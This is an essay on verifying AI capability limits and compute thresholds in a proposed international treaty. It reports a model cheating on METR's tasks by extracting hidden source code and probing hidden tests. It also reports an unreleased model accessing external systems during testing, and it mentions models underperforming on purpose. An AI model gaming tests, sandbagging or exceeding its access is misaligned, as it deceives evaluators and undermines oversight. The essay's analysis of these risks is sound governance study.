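Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter. It scored higher on the adapter with no reasoning effort than on the Standard harness with the maximum, and every adapter run cost less than the cheapest Standard run. A rule that fixed the inference budget but not the harness would therefore not have accounted for most of the difference.

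OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the text passed 175,000 characters, so the model repeatedly had to work out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI ran this comparison itself and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with this result.

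ARC Prize keeps both harnesses because the Standard harness compares companies' models under the same conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. A safety limit needs the adapter result, since users will have those features. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9 per cent from the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness.

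A regulator can't correct for the harness with a fixed adjustment either. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured the safety of six models, not their capability, with three scaffolds. Two made almost no difference on average. With the third, which splits a task into parts and combines the results, Claude Opus 4.6's safety score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

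Scoring can matter as much as the harness. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

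| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considered none of these estimates a robust measurement. If an agreement prohibited models with a horizon above 24 hours, only the first estimate would put GPT-5.6 Sol within the limit, and the interval for that estimate extends well past 24 hours.

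None of the three ways to score cheating is clearly right for a ban. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it did not show. Leaving it out removes evidence about long tasks, where data is already scarce. The Decoder, a news site, reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, and without the cheating attempts METR had no data for several of the informative long tasks. AISI has people read the transcripts of its published tests to check that cheating has not inflated the results. This can identify cheating, but a ban would still need a rule for how to score it.

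METR nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. METR based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. This is a sensible way to reach a judgement, but it would be hard to write into a treaty as a pass mark.

### Testing before training ends

MIRI makes the most basic objection to a capability limit, which is that a dangerous model already exists by the time a test finds what it can do. Someone could steal the model, or it could do damage during the test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal security testing. OpenAI responded by tightening its controls and pausing its largest planned reinforcement learning (RL) run.

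Developers can reduce this risk by testing at checkpoints and stopping if the scores get too close to the limit. According to the commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy required tests after every fourfold increase in "effective" compute, including during a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is raw compute adjusted for better training methods. A later version relaxed the interval to a fourfold increase or six months. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is similar, with the law firm Gilbert + Tobin describing lighter tests at suitable trigger points and a full assessment before a model goes on the market.

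If tests come at every fourfold increase in compute, a developer who tests at a quarter of the final compute does the other three-quarters of the training before the next test. This spacing also suits RL poorly. R1-Zero's RL run added less than 4 per cent to the pretraining compute and took about eight days. A trigger based on raw training compute would not have required any test during the run, and a three-month schedule could easily have missed it. Developers would have to schedule tests during RL by the number of training steps. At R1-Zero's average speed, testing every 1,000 steps would have meant a test about every 19 hours.

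Cost should not prevent frequent testing. AISI reported an average cost of about $10 for attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens, so one round of its 71 security tasks, with five attempts each, would cost around $3,600. Tasks that need a billion tokens would cost perhaps 20 times as much. That is still affordable at a few checkpoints, since MIRI estimates that a training run at its limit of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars.

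The harder problem is that a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining has not yet had the post-training that makes its abilities usable. R1-Zero's raw base model would have scored only a fifth of R1-Zero's final score in competition mathematics. To measure the finished model's abilities, testers would have to post-train each checkpoint. Doing this at four checkpoints, with as much compute each time as R1-Zero's RL used, would add about 15 per cent to the pretraining compute. The testers would also be creating the model they were checking for, though earlier and under closer supervision.

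### Why a low score proves little

Testing a model gives a lower bound on its capability, but a ban requires an upper bound. Completing a task shows that the model can do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have used a small budget, a poor scaffold or the wrong prompt.

How much a failure tells an inspector depends on how good the test is at bringing out the ability. Suppose each attempt gives a positive result with probability q₁ if the model has the ability and q₀ if it does not. After n independent attempts without a positive result, the odds that the model has the ability are multiplied by

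((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))^n.

If a test never gives a false positive (q₀ = 0) and q₁ is 30 per cent, ten failures cut the odds that the model has the capability by a factor of about 35. If q₁ is 1 per cent, they cut the odds by only a tenth. The formula also overstates the evidence from repeated failures when attempts share a bad harness, because it assumes they are independent and they tend to fail together.

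To estimate q₁, testers need a reference model known to have the ability, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls a positive control. They can find one for skills that current models already have. But the abilities that matter most for a ban on superintelligence are ones no model has yet, so no reference model exists for them, and making one would defeat the purpose of the ban.

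Testers can at least find out whether their inference budget was too small. McFadyen and colleagues look at how fast the score y is still rising when a model reaches the budget's cap:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The measure g is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a value below 1 counts as a plateau. If a score rises from 60 to 62 per cent between 25 and 50 million tokens, g is 6.6, so the test has stopped too early. All ten models that took AISI's security tasks were still improving at the 50-million-token cap. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which more compute no longer lets a model complete harder tasks. But a plateau applies only to the protocol tested. Astra's scores on the Standard harness rose by just a few points between the top settings, yet they were far below what the model could achieve with a better memory.

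A model may also underperform on purpose, or its developer may make it underperform. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) concludes that behavioural tests give no upper bound on a model's ability unless the model cooperates.

### Leaving room for later gains

The usual answer is to set the pass mark below the capability level that would cause real concern. METR (2025) includes "appropriate safety margins" in its model safety framework for developers, and some companies refer to a safety buffer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one such company's framework for explaining little about the size of its buffer, including which later improvements the company considered.

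Several measurements suggest how large a margin might have to be:

- *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired about 33 per cent of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold using the same model reached 62.2 per cent.
- Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, improved an agent's score on a set of hacking tasks by more than 40 per cent relative to its starting level, using eight hours on one H100 chip or the equivalent.
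- AISI found gains of up to 59 per cent on simulated network attacks when it raised the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens, without any special skill on the operator's part.
- GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings.

Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims a much larger gain. It reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16 per cent. Nobody appears to have verified this, and the company does not say clearly whether both scores come from the same games.

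These figures compare a modest set-up with a better one, often at about the same time. They don't measure how far users improve on the results of a careful launch-time test over the following years, which is what a regulator would most want to know. They are also hard to turn into a general margin, because scores are capped at 100 per cent, so a score of 62.7 per cent cannot double as a score of 33 per cent can.

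Time horizons are easier to work with. In AISI's security tests, a twentyfold larger token budget lengthened the horizon about sevenfold. If an agreement barred systems that could manage 40-hour security tasks, a test at the smaller budget would have to set its limit below 6 hours to allow for this difference. That margin would have to grow over time, because AISI's trend in horizons for models released over the past year is about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. Testing at the larger budget would remove the need for that margin, leaving one only for better scaffolds, fine-tuning and still larger budgets.

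Testing with fine-tuning would reduce the uncertainty further. The eight chip-hours that Wei and colleagues used are at most about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, thousands of times less than MIRI's cap on post-training, so a test that left out fine-tuning on this scale would miss what almost any user could do. Testing everything the cap allows would take far more compute, since a single recipe run at the scale of R1-Zero takes about 100,000 chip-hours.

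Goemans and colleagues suggest testing what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than what the model could ever do. This makes the test feasible, but the result depends on the actor. A criminal group and a state with secret data on software flaws or weapons would get different results from the same weights. Goemans and colleagues also recommend retesting released models when new techniques appear, and forecasting later gains. They consider forecasts more promising for inference than for scaffolds, but too unreliable at present to base safety decisions on. Retesting helps while a company can still restrict access to its model, but the company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

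### Access for inspectors

States that sign an agreement might not share their tests or their models. A published test soon stops working, because developers can train on it. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* notes that modern RL runs increasingly resemble benchmarks and that a leading testing platform also serves as a training platform. Tests for weapons or hacking skills may also contain knowledge that a government wants to keep secret. Model owners have as much reason to protect their models' weights.

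Joint inspectors could run secret tests at the developer's site, or in a data centre that both sides trust, without taking the weights. METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that part of this already works between a company and an outside organisation. OpenAI gave METR access through an online interface to the finished model, a version called "railfree", and the model's raw reasoning, so METR did not need to hold the weights. An inspector working this way would also need to check the outputs to confirm that the declared model was answering.

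The terms of METR's access would be too weak for a treaty. METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR did not change its conclusions, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on confidential information. It also warns readers not to treat the review as formal oversight. Treaty inspectors would need the right to choose the tests, have the model fine-tuned, and report the results to all parties without the developer's consent. A government worried about its military secrets might refuse all three.

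### Using tests with a compute limit

Tests are most useful for proving that a model is too capable. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network without cheating, an inspector doesn't need to know how much compute its developer used or whether a teacher model wrote the training data. A positive result could therefore justify restricting a model below every compute limit, such as a small distilled model or an old one with a new scaffold.

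Tests can also show whether a compute limit is set correctly. Inspectors could take the strongest permitted models, fine-tune them, give them large inference budgets, and measure how close they come to the forbidden level of capability. If any came too close, the parties could lower the limit before anyone trained the next generation.

A low score is much weaker evidence, so it should not exempt a model from a compute limit. In the EU, developers can use benchmark results to rebut a classification based on compute. Under a ban, a similar procedure would allow a developer to keep a large model because testers had failed to bring out its abilities. Inspectors also can't test a model they don't know about, so they would still need to monitor chips to find undeclared training. They would also need a limit in FLOP to stop a dangerous run before it produced anything to test.

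## A halt on large training runs that leaves existing models in use

A ban on large training runs is the mildest of the proposed halts on AI development. Developers could build no new models above a set size, but people could keep using existing ones. The draft treaty that MIRI's Technical Governance Team released in November 2025 is the most detailed text for such a halt. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft limits post-training as well as pretraining, so it closes part of the gap in pretraining-compute thresholds. How much of the gap remains depends on a few definitions and on how capable existing models could become without another large training run.

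### The draft's limits and its revisions

The draft sets three limits on training and one on groups of chips:

| Limit | Level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | No training run may exceed it |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP | No post-training run may exceed it |
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | Larger runs need approval in advance |
| Covered chip cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | Larger groups of chips must be in declared, monitored facilities |

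A developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to hand over the training code, give supervised access to the training data and estimate the total compute. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and either could demand changes. The run could use only techniques on an approved list. A technical body set up under the agreement could ask for checkpoints and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The body could also grant exceptions for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

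These numbers have stayed the same through several versions. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, already had all four. But it allowed a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to proceed if the international agency did not reply within 30 days, and its article on training had no whitelist. The November text requires explicit approval and leaves more of the verification to the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) still refers readers to that text. The conference version that Scher and colleagues published in July 2026 keeps the limits of 10^24 FLOP, 10^22 FLOP and 16 H100-equivalents.

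### What the definitions count

The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". Its examples are pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (RL) and iterative self-play, along with large searches for good training settings if they update parameters. A developer therefore can't avoid the limits by calling a run fine-tuning. Using low-precision arithmetic doesn't get around them either, because the draft counts the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

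Rollouts probably count as training. The definition names self-play, and in self-play like AlphaGo Zero's, nearly all the computation goes into playing the games, so excluding the games would exclude most of the process. But no article settles the point, and a developer could argue that chips generating rollouts are only running a model. The difference is large when developers discard most of the output. If a developer trains on one generated token in ten, each training token takes 26N FLOP with rollouts counted and 6N without, where N is the number of active parameters. If rollouts didn't count, that developer could do more than four times as much training under the same cap.

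A teacher model's output is harder to bring within the definition. Writing examples changes no weights, and the teacher may finish long before anyone trains a student on them. An inspector could treat the writing as part of the student's training, unless the developer bought the dataset or made it before the agreement took effect. No article adds the teacher's training compute to the student's total. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors would see the examples and could refuse approval. DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model took only about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so DeepSeek would not have had to show inspectors anything. The halt also leaves the world's strongest models available as teachers.

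The draft does not specify whether to add up successive runs on the same model. Its limits apply to "any training run" and "any post-training run", and the notes say the second limit is meant to prevent large modifications to existing models. A series of small runs could defeat that purpose. This matters less between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, because inspectors have to approve each run and could refuse the next one. Runs below 10^22 need no approval, so eleven runs of 9.5 × 10^21 FLOP could together exceed 10^23 without any review. The parties could object under Article I, which forbids activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence, but they would have to argue about what the series had achieved instead of showing that it exceeded a compute limit.

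Two other definitions affect how much RL a developer can do. All training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, whatever the method. Without this rule, a company could continue pretraining an old model with almost 10^24 FLOP. Developers can do more RL on new models, because the draft's definition of pretraining includes RL that comes before any adaptation to particular tasks. A developer might try to do general reasoning training early so that it counts toward the pretraining limit of 10^24 FLOP instead of the post-training limit of 10^23.

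### What the draft does about inference

No article of the draft limits how long a model may reason, how many attempts it may make or how many copies may work together. The draft's list of methods used to create frontier models excludes anything that leaves the weights unchanged, such as prompting.

Article VIII restricts research that would materially advance toward superintelligence. The only AI methods it names are training methods, but according to the notes, the ban also has to cover better algorithms for inference. If the parties follow the notes, a company could use every scaffold known on the day the agreement took effect but could not develop much better ones. That would slow one source of capability gains, but it would be difficult to enforce, since people can discover a better prompt or procedure during ordinary work and test it without a large cluster.

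Article XIII of the draft also lets the technical body evaluate models made by declared training or post-training, and use the results to revise the limits. The notes give the example of a new prompting method that makes an old model perform much better. As written, though, the article would not cover an old model that nobody had declared for further training, however capable it was.

Some provisions could restrict inference indirectly. The parties may cap annual production of AI chips, leaving room for replacements and modest expansion, and the technical body may limit how fast chips run. The stated aims are to prevent stockpiling and make training easier to distinguish from inference, but both measures would also limit the total compute available for running models. They would do little to constrain a user who needs only a few very long runs.

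### What 10^23 FLOP buys

The table below shows how much RL the post-training cap allows at 8N FLOP per token for generating a rollout and training on it. The smallest model in the table, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, activates 5.1 billion parameters per token.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Rollouts of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | 2.5 trillion | 245 million |
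| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 340 billion | 34 million |
| Llama 3, largest version | 405 billion | 31 billion | 3 million |

The cap therefore allows about 80 times as much RL on the first model as on the last, though all three took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. A limit in FLOP allows more RL on models that use fewer parameters at a time.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million rollouts. The cap would allow more than six times that number on the same base model, even at 10,000 tokens each. Epoch AI's estimate would put the run at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the cap, but DeepSeek's own figures imply at most a tenth of Epoch's estimate, so the run would have been legal with the inspectors' approval. It would not have needed approval if its rollouts averaged fewer than about 6,300 tokens, because the total would then have been below 10^22 FLOP. The RL stage of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter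 model also falls below 10^22 FLOP, based on its token count.

For the leading companies, however, the draft's cap would prevent RL at the scale they now use to improve their best models. xAI's chart for Grok 4 shows about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. A company that did the same with a model pretrained on 10^25 FLOP would exceed the cap a hundredfold.

How much a further 10^23 FLOP would improve such a model depends on what the company uses the compute for. If the model has already had 10^25 FLOP of RL on mathematics, another 10^23 of the same kind increases the total by 1 per cent. If scores rise by a constant amount for each tenfold increase in compute, that 1 per cent raises them by less than half a per cent of that amount. The model could improve much more in a subject where it has had few exercises, as R1-Zero did in mathematics. The post-training cap is therefore much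 better at slowing general progress than at stopping a company from adding one new skill. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors could check the training data for attempts to add such a skill, and the notes suggest checking for training aimed at automating AI research.

### Ten weeks on 16 chips

The limit on clusters is meant to make an illegal run on unmonitored chips too slow to be worthwhile. According to the notes, 16 H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years, which is impractically long. But 10^23 takes only about ten weeks, and a small group could wait that long.

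RL would take far longer. At the speed implied by Olmo 3's token counts and chip-hours, 16 H100s would need about 14 years to reach 10^23 FLOP. Memory is another obstacle. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total, and DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Updating every weight also requires storing a gradient for each one, which takes another 1,342 gigabytes at two bytes each. Training on 16 H100s would therefore require keeping some of the data off the chips, using a smaller model or training small added components.

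Supervised fine-tuning and distillation are much better suited to small clusters. At the notes' assumed speed, 16 H100s could repeat DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distillation in 30 to 44 hours, and the draft would allow it. Over a year, the same 16 chips could perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP of training, five times the post-training cap, while keeping each run below 10^22 FLOP.

A larger hidden cluster could finish a prohibited run sooner. MIRI concedes that a limit of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably, and according to the notes, clusters of fewer than 100 chips would probably be hard to find. Under the draft, a party that suspects a secret site can request a challenge inspection. The United States and China must both agree to it, and the host country then has 24 hours to grant access. With 1,000 chips, a run of 10^23 FLOP takes 28 hours, so it could be nearly over by the time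 inspectors entered.

### Why the draft exempts existing models

MIRI would leave existing models in use partly because it believes they could not yet cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. Many of the strongest also have public weights, and no treaty could make people give back the copies they had downloaded. The annotated draft counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Preventing large changes to existing models seemed feasible, because a large change needs many chips.

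Letting people keep using existing models also makes the agreement easier to accept. Countries that joined could keep their AI services and their chips, while countries outside would lose access to new ones. Barnett, a member of the MIRI team, expects business, government and private life to depend more on AI, and argues that a halt would be less politically difficult if people could keep the systems they already had.

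MIRI relies on other parts of the agreement to keep the exemption safe. Research limits are supposed to prevent methods that get much more out of the same compute, and the whitelist is supposed to keep illicit discoveries out of larger runs. If these fail, the parties can lower the compute limits. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower them immediately for 30 days. Keeping them lower after that would require the consent of both the United States and China, so either could restore the old limits by refusing.

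MIRI acknowledges that the numbers are uncertain. It calls the limit of 10^24 FLOP a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence within it using the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins. It describes a second gamble that secret research after that date would not make 10^22 FLOP enough to train one. Because nobody knows where the danger begins, MIRI recommends keeping capabilities below the current frontier as a precaution.

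That precaution applies only to new models. A company restricted to 10^24 FLOP would probably build something weaker than the best existing model. But that model would remain in use, and its owner could fine-tune it, improve its scaffold within the research rules and give it more inference compute. The draft therefore depends on a further gamble, that the strongest model that exists when the agreement begins would stay safe after all the improvements that are permitted or undetectable under the agreement.

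Scher and colleagues believe the draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but they accept that new development methods could weaken it. In the full paper, they call innovations that make much better use of inference or fine-tuning a major risk to the agreement, partly because these might arrive with little warning. They cite OpenAI's o-series as an early sign that progress may start to depend less on large training runs. They still chose to permit existing chips and models, as a compromise between safety and the benefits of current AI.

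### Restraining training before inference

Barnett's *The Closing Window*, from August 2026, gives the fullest argument for restricting training while leaving inference unrestricted. The argument is that clusters large enough to train a frontier model are few and conspicuous, while the finished model can run on a few chips. A government therefore has fewer sites to monitor if it wants to prevent a dangerous model from being trained than if it wants to prevent its use, which would require watching every small cluster that could run it.

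The problem becomes much harder once such a model exists, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves many checkpoints. The weights of the largest open models are only about a terabyte. A developer could secretly keep a copy, or extract one from secure hardware more easily than an outsider could. Even if the developer deleted every copy, a rival state would have little reason to believe it.

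Barnett concludes that governments should act before anyone trains a dangerous model. If one appeared, they would have to monitor inference as well, either by detecting forbidden work such as weapons design or by checking that chips ran only approved models. They would also have to control small clusters, which he thinks might be prohibitively difficult. Sixteen H100s have just enough memory to hold a terabyte of weights, so under the current draft, people could run the largest open models on unmonitored chips.

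He treats inference scaling as a possible cause of this situation. His table of 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI lists new paradigms and inference scaling as one entry. He marks this entry as almost impossible to reverse and says it could lead directly to a catastrophically dangerous model.

The argument gives good reasons to halt large training runs early, but it doesn't show that leaving inference unrestricted is safe at any particular date, because that depends on what the existing models can do.

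### Are existing models safe to exempt?

Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm itself or substantially help to develop a system that could. He also includes any model that someone could modify to do either. He thinks current models do not meet this definition, so their use could continue.

Because the definition covers modification, testing the model as its developer released it is not enough. Evaluators would have to consider the model after 10^23 FLOP of well-chosen post-training, in a good scaffold and with a large inference budget, and, if its weights are public, after a long series of small fine-tuning runs that no inspector saw. Tests are poor at ruling out an ability even in a single known system, and worse at ruling it out in every system that people could make from the same weights.

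Ruiloba Portilla cites a compute-equivalent gain of about ten for reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions, which gives some idea of how much a model might improve. A developer could probably give an older chat model reasoning training within the draft's cap. The most advanced models have already had this training, so they have less to gain from it.

He judged the draft's limits still viable despite inference scaling, but Barnett mentored the project, so his assessment is not independent. The result is also more reassuring about new models than about old ones. If training compute largely determines how much a model can gain from longer reasoning, the large models that the halt would leave in use have the most to gain.

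The most worrying use would be AI research, because a model that could do it well would weaken the limits on research as well as those on training. Inspectors could interview human researchers and keep track of where they work, but thousands of copies of a model could look for better algorithms on chips that were officially only running inference. According to the draft's notes, existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence much in this way as of August 2025. METR later concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but a model could help substantially without fully automating it, and that would be enough to meet Barnett's definition.

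Delaying the agreement makes its exemption for existing models riskier. When MIRI explained its thresholds, it imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years later. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Negotiators could offset this for new models by lowering the 10^24 FLOP limit before signing. They couldn't do the same for existing models, because every model released before the agreement takes effect would be exempt, and its weights might already be public.

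### Criticism from outside MIRI

Ord's argument that inference compute can substitute for training compute applies to such a halt. MIRI's limit leaves some margin for this substitution because it is well below the compute used to train the best current models. But Ord's argument also applies to those models, which start from a much higher level.

Readers of MIRI's post on the online forum LessWrong raised two other objections. One reader said the limit of 10^24 FLOP is so far below the 10^25 in the EU AI Act and the 10^26 in California's SB 53 that policymakers might dismiss it as extreme. The same reader supported the proposal and suspected that the existing thresholds reflected political feasibility more than safety. The comparison matters politically, but those thresholds only trigger duties, so a ban at a tenth or a hundredth of them is much more restrictive than the difference in FLOP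 alone would make it.

The other objection came from a reader who thought someone might be able to build a superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about 27 hours. Nobody could enforce a limit that low, so the reader argued that a plan should not depend on enforcing it. MIRI's answer is to restrict research so that nobody finds such an efficient method. This may buy time, but it does not solve the problem if the method is a simple change to fine-tuning or inference that many people could discover.

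An improvement to an existing model could make the exemption unsafe even if the result falls far short of superintelligence. Some useful improvements, such as fine-tuning on a thousand worked solutions, already take less than 10^20 FLOP.

### What amendments could fix

Negotiators could fix some of the draft's weaknesses by changing its wording, without changing the basic plan. They could state that a run's compute includes all rollouts, even discarded ones, and the compute used to generate data for the run. They could set a single allowance for all post-training on a model since the agreement began, tracked through lineage records, so that a series of small runs would be counted together. They could also extend Article XIII to models that predate the agreement, and use the exception for safety evaluations to let inspectors fine-tune those models before testing them.

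Adding up compute across training runs would work best in declared facilities, where inspectors already monitor the chips. It would do little about models with public weights, because someone could download one, fine-tune it privately and publish the result with no record of the compute used. The next person could then start from that version.

Lower limits would cover more of the gap but would be harder to enforce. Reducing the post-training cap to 10^22 FLOP would prohibit a repeat of R1-Zero only if its rollouts were fairly long, and it would still allow all of DeepSeek's distillations. Prohibiting the 32-billion-parameter distillation would require a cap close to 10^21 FLOP. Sixteen H100s reach that in about 18 hours and a single H100 in about 12 days, so inspectors would have to track individual chips. Even then, the limit would not restrict longer reasoning by existing models.

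## A freeze on all training, and switching off the chips

If every compute limit leaves room for some post-training, an obvious remedy is to set the limit at zero. A freeze on all training would forbid any change to the weights of general-purpose models but let people keep using existing ones. A chip shutdown would stop that use as well. As laws, both seem to avoid the gap in compute thresholds, because a violation depends on whether any training or chip use happened, not on how much. Inspectors could also rely on this yes-or-no test to check a shutdown, but mostly not to check a freeze.

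### Why zero looks simpler than a number

The argument for a freeze has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To enforce a compute limit, inspectors need a total for each model. They have to size every run, decide how to weight each stage and decide how much of a teacher's compute to charge to its students.
2. Under a freeze nobody needs the total, because any update to the weights is a breach.
3. Whether weights have changed is a yes-or-no question, which inspectors can settle by comparing two files.
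4. A freeze is therefore easier to verify than a limit, and no post-training can slip past the count.

A freeze would be simpler to write. The hypothetical model whose total ranged from 8 × 10^23 to more than 10^26 FLOP, depending on the counting rule, would be illegal under any of those rules. A company would gain nothing by splitting its training into small runs, moving reasoning tasks into pretraining, or leaving discarded rollouts out of its figures.

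Inspecting declared data centres would also become easier in some ways. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help verify limits on AI research, one of which is to let chips run only approved models. Under a freeze, inspectors could close the list of approved models on the first day and check each file's hash against it. Data centres could also switch to inference-only chips, which Scher and Thiergart include among the technologies that need early development. A current sensor on a supply cable would also be more useful, because under a freeze a single training update is enough to prove a breach.

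### Inference as cover

Inspectors can compare two files only if they have both. A developer who trained in secret would keep the new weights off the register, so inspectors would have to catch the training on chips that also do a lot of permitted work. They would still need methods for telling updates from inference in runs of any size.

At the data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, inspectors have to account for 99.97 per cent of a year's work to enforce MIRI's post-training cap. A freeze on all training would require them to account for even more. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on a thousand worked solutions takes about 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP, which the whole cluster could do in a third of a second. To rule out one such run, inspectors would have to account for all but one part in 90 million of the year's work. Re-running random samples would not help much, because the run takes only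 about one of the 88 million chip-hours in the year's register. To have a 95 per cent chance of picking the false entry that hides it, inspectors would have to re-run 95 per cent of the register.

False alarms would also matter more. Under a cap of 10^23 FLOP, inspectors can ignore a brief alarm on one chip, but under a freeze every alarm might be a breach. In practice, inspectors would have to choose the smallest run they try to detect, so verification would still need a threshold even though the law had none. That threshold would do less harm than one in the law, because if inspectors did find an altered model, its owner could not argue that the run was small enough to be legal.

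A freeze would probably need exceptions as well. Because it covers only general-purpose models, companies could still train systems to read medical scans or drive cars. Barnett points out that if some training is allowed, monitors must be able to verify that only approved work is running. An update would then no longer prove a breach, and inspectors would have to find out which model it belonged to. Safety repairs raise the same problem, because a developer whose model helps people carry out cyberattacks would normally train it to refuse.

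The law would also have to define what counts as a change to the weights. Low-rank adaptation trains only added components, so a ban on altering existing files would not cover it, though the broad definition of training in MIRI's draft probably would. But converting weights to a lower precision changes nearly every number in the file without adding any ability, so inspectors who relied on hashes to detect changes would have to approve each converted copy.

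### Open models on small clusters

None of this helps with chips that inspectors don't know about. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. He cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that for about half of the innovations, developers needed less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s could perform 10^21 FLOP in about 35 hours, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed.

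Anyone with a cluster of this kind could download an open model and fine-tune it. A freeze would make this fine-tuning illegal but would not make it easier to detect. Sixteen H100s could finish the run on a thousand worked solutions in under four minutes.

Two things limit the threat that secret training on this scale poses to a freeze on general progress. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret researcher would eventually need enough chips to attract attention. Most researchers would also obey the law. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. But neither offers much protection against someone who already has a capable open model and wants to add one dangerous skill.

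A freeze would ban training a student model, but a teacher model could still generate examples for distillation, because generating them changes no weights. A state or company could build a large, carefully filtered dataset during the freeze and train on it later, either in secret or once the freeze ended. The same applies to the cycle Ord describes, in which a model reasons at length and a successor is trained on its answers. The long reasoning would be legal, so a violator would have to hide only the short training run at the end.

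### Better systems around frozen weights

A freeze does not prevent gains that need no training, such as those from AISI's larger token budgets or the two settings that OpenAI changed for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent can also keep notes and read them before its next task, so it can build up experience while its weights stay the same.

Companies would have strong reasons to move researchers from training to scaffolds and search, since no other route to improvement would be legal. Scher argues that a durable halt has to cover compute, algorithms and data together, so that progress in one does not offset limits on another. A freeze without rules on research would restrict the use of compute for training but not its other uses.

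Existing models could help with this work. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) mentions a METR study from November, which found that AI assistance has almost doubled the speed at which Anthropic improves its models. Much of that help couldn't be used immediately during a freeze, but the models could still design scaffolds, or work out better training methods to use once the freeze ended or failed.

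### Article VII, paragraph 3

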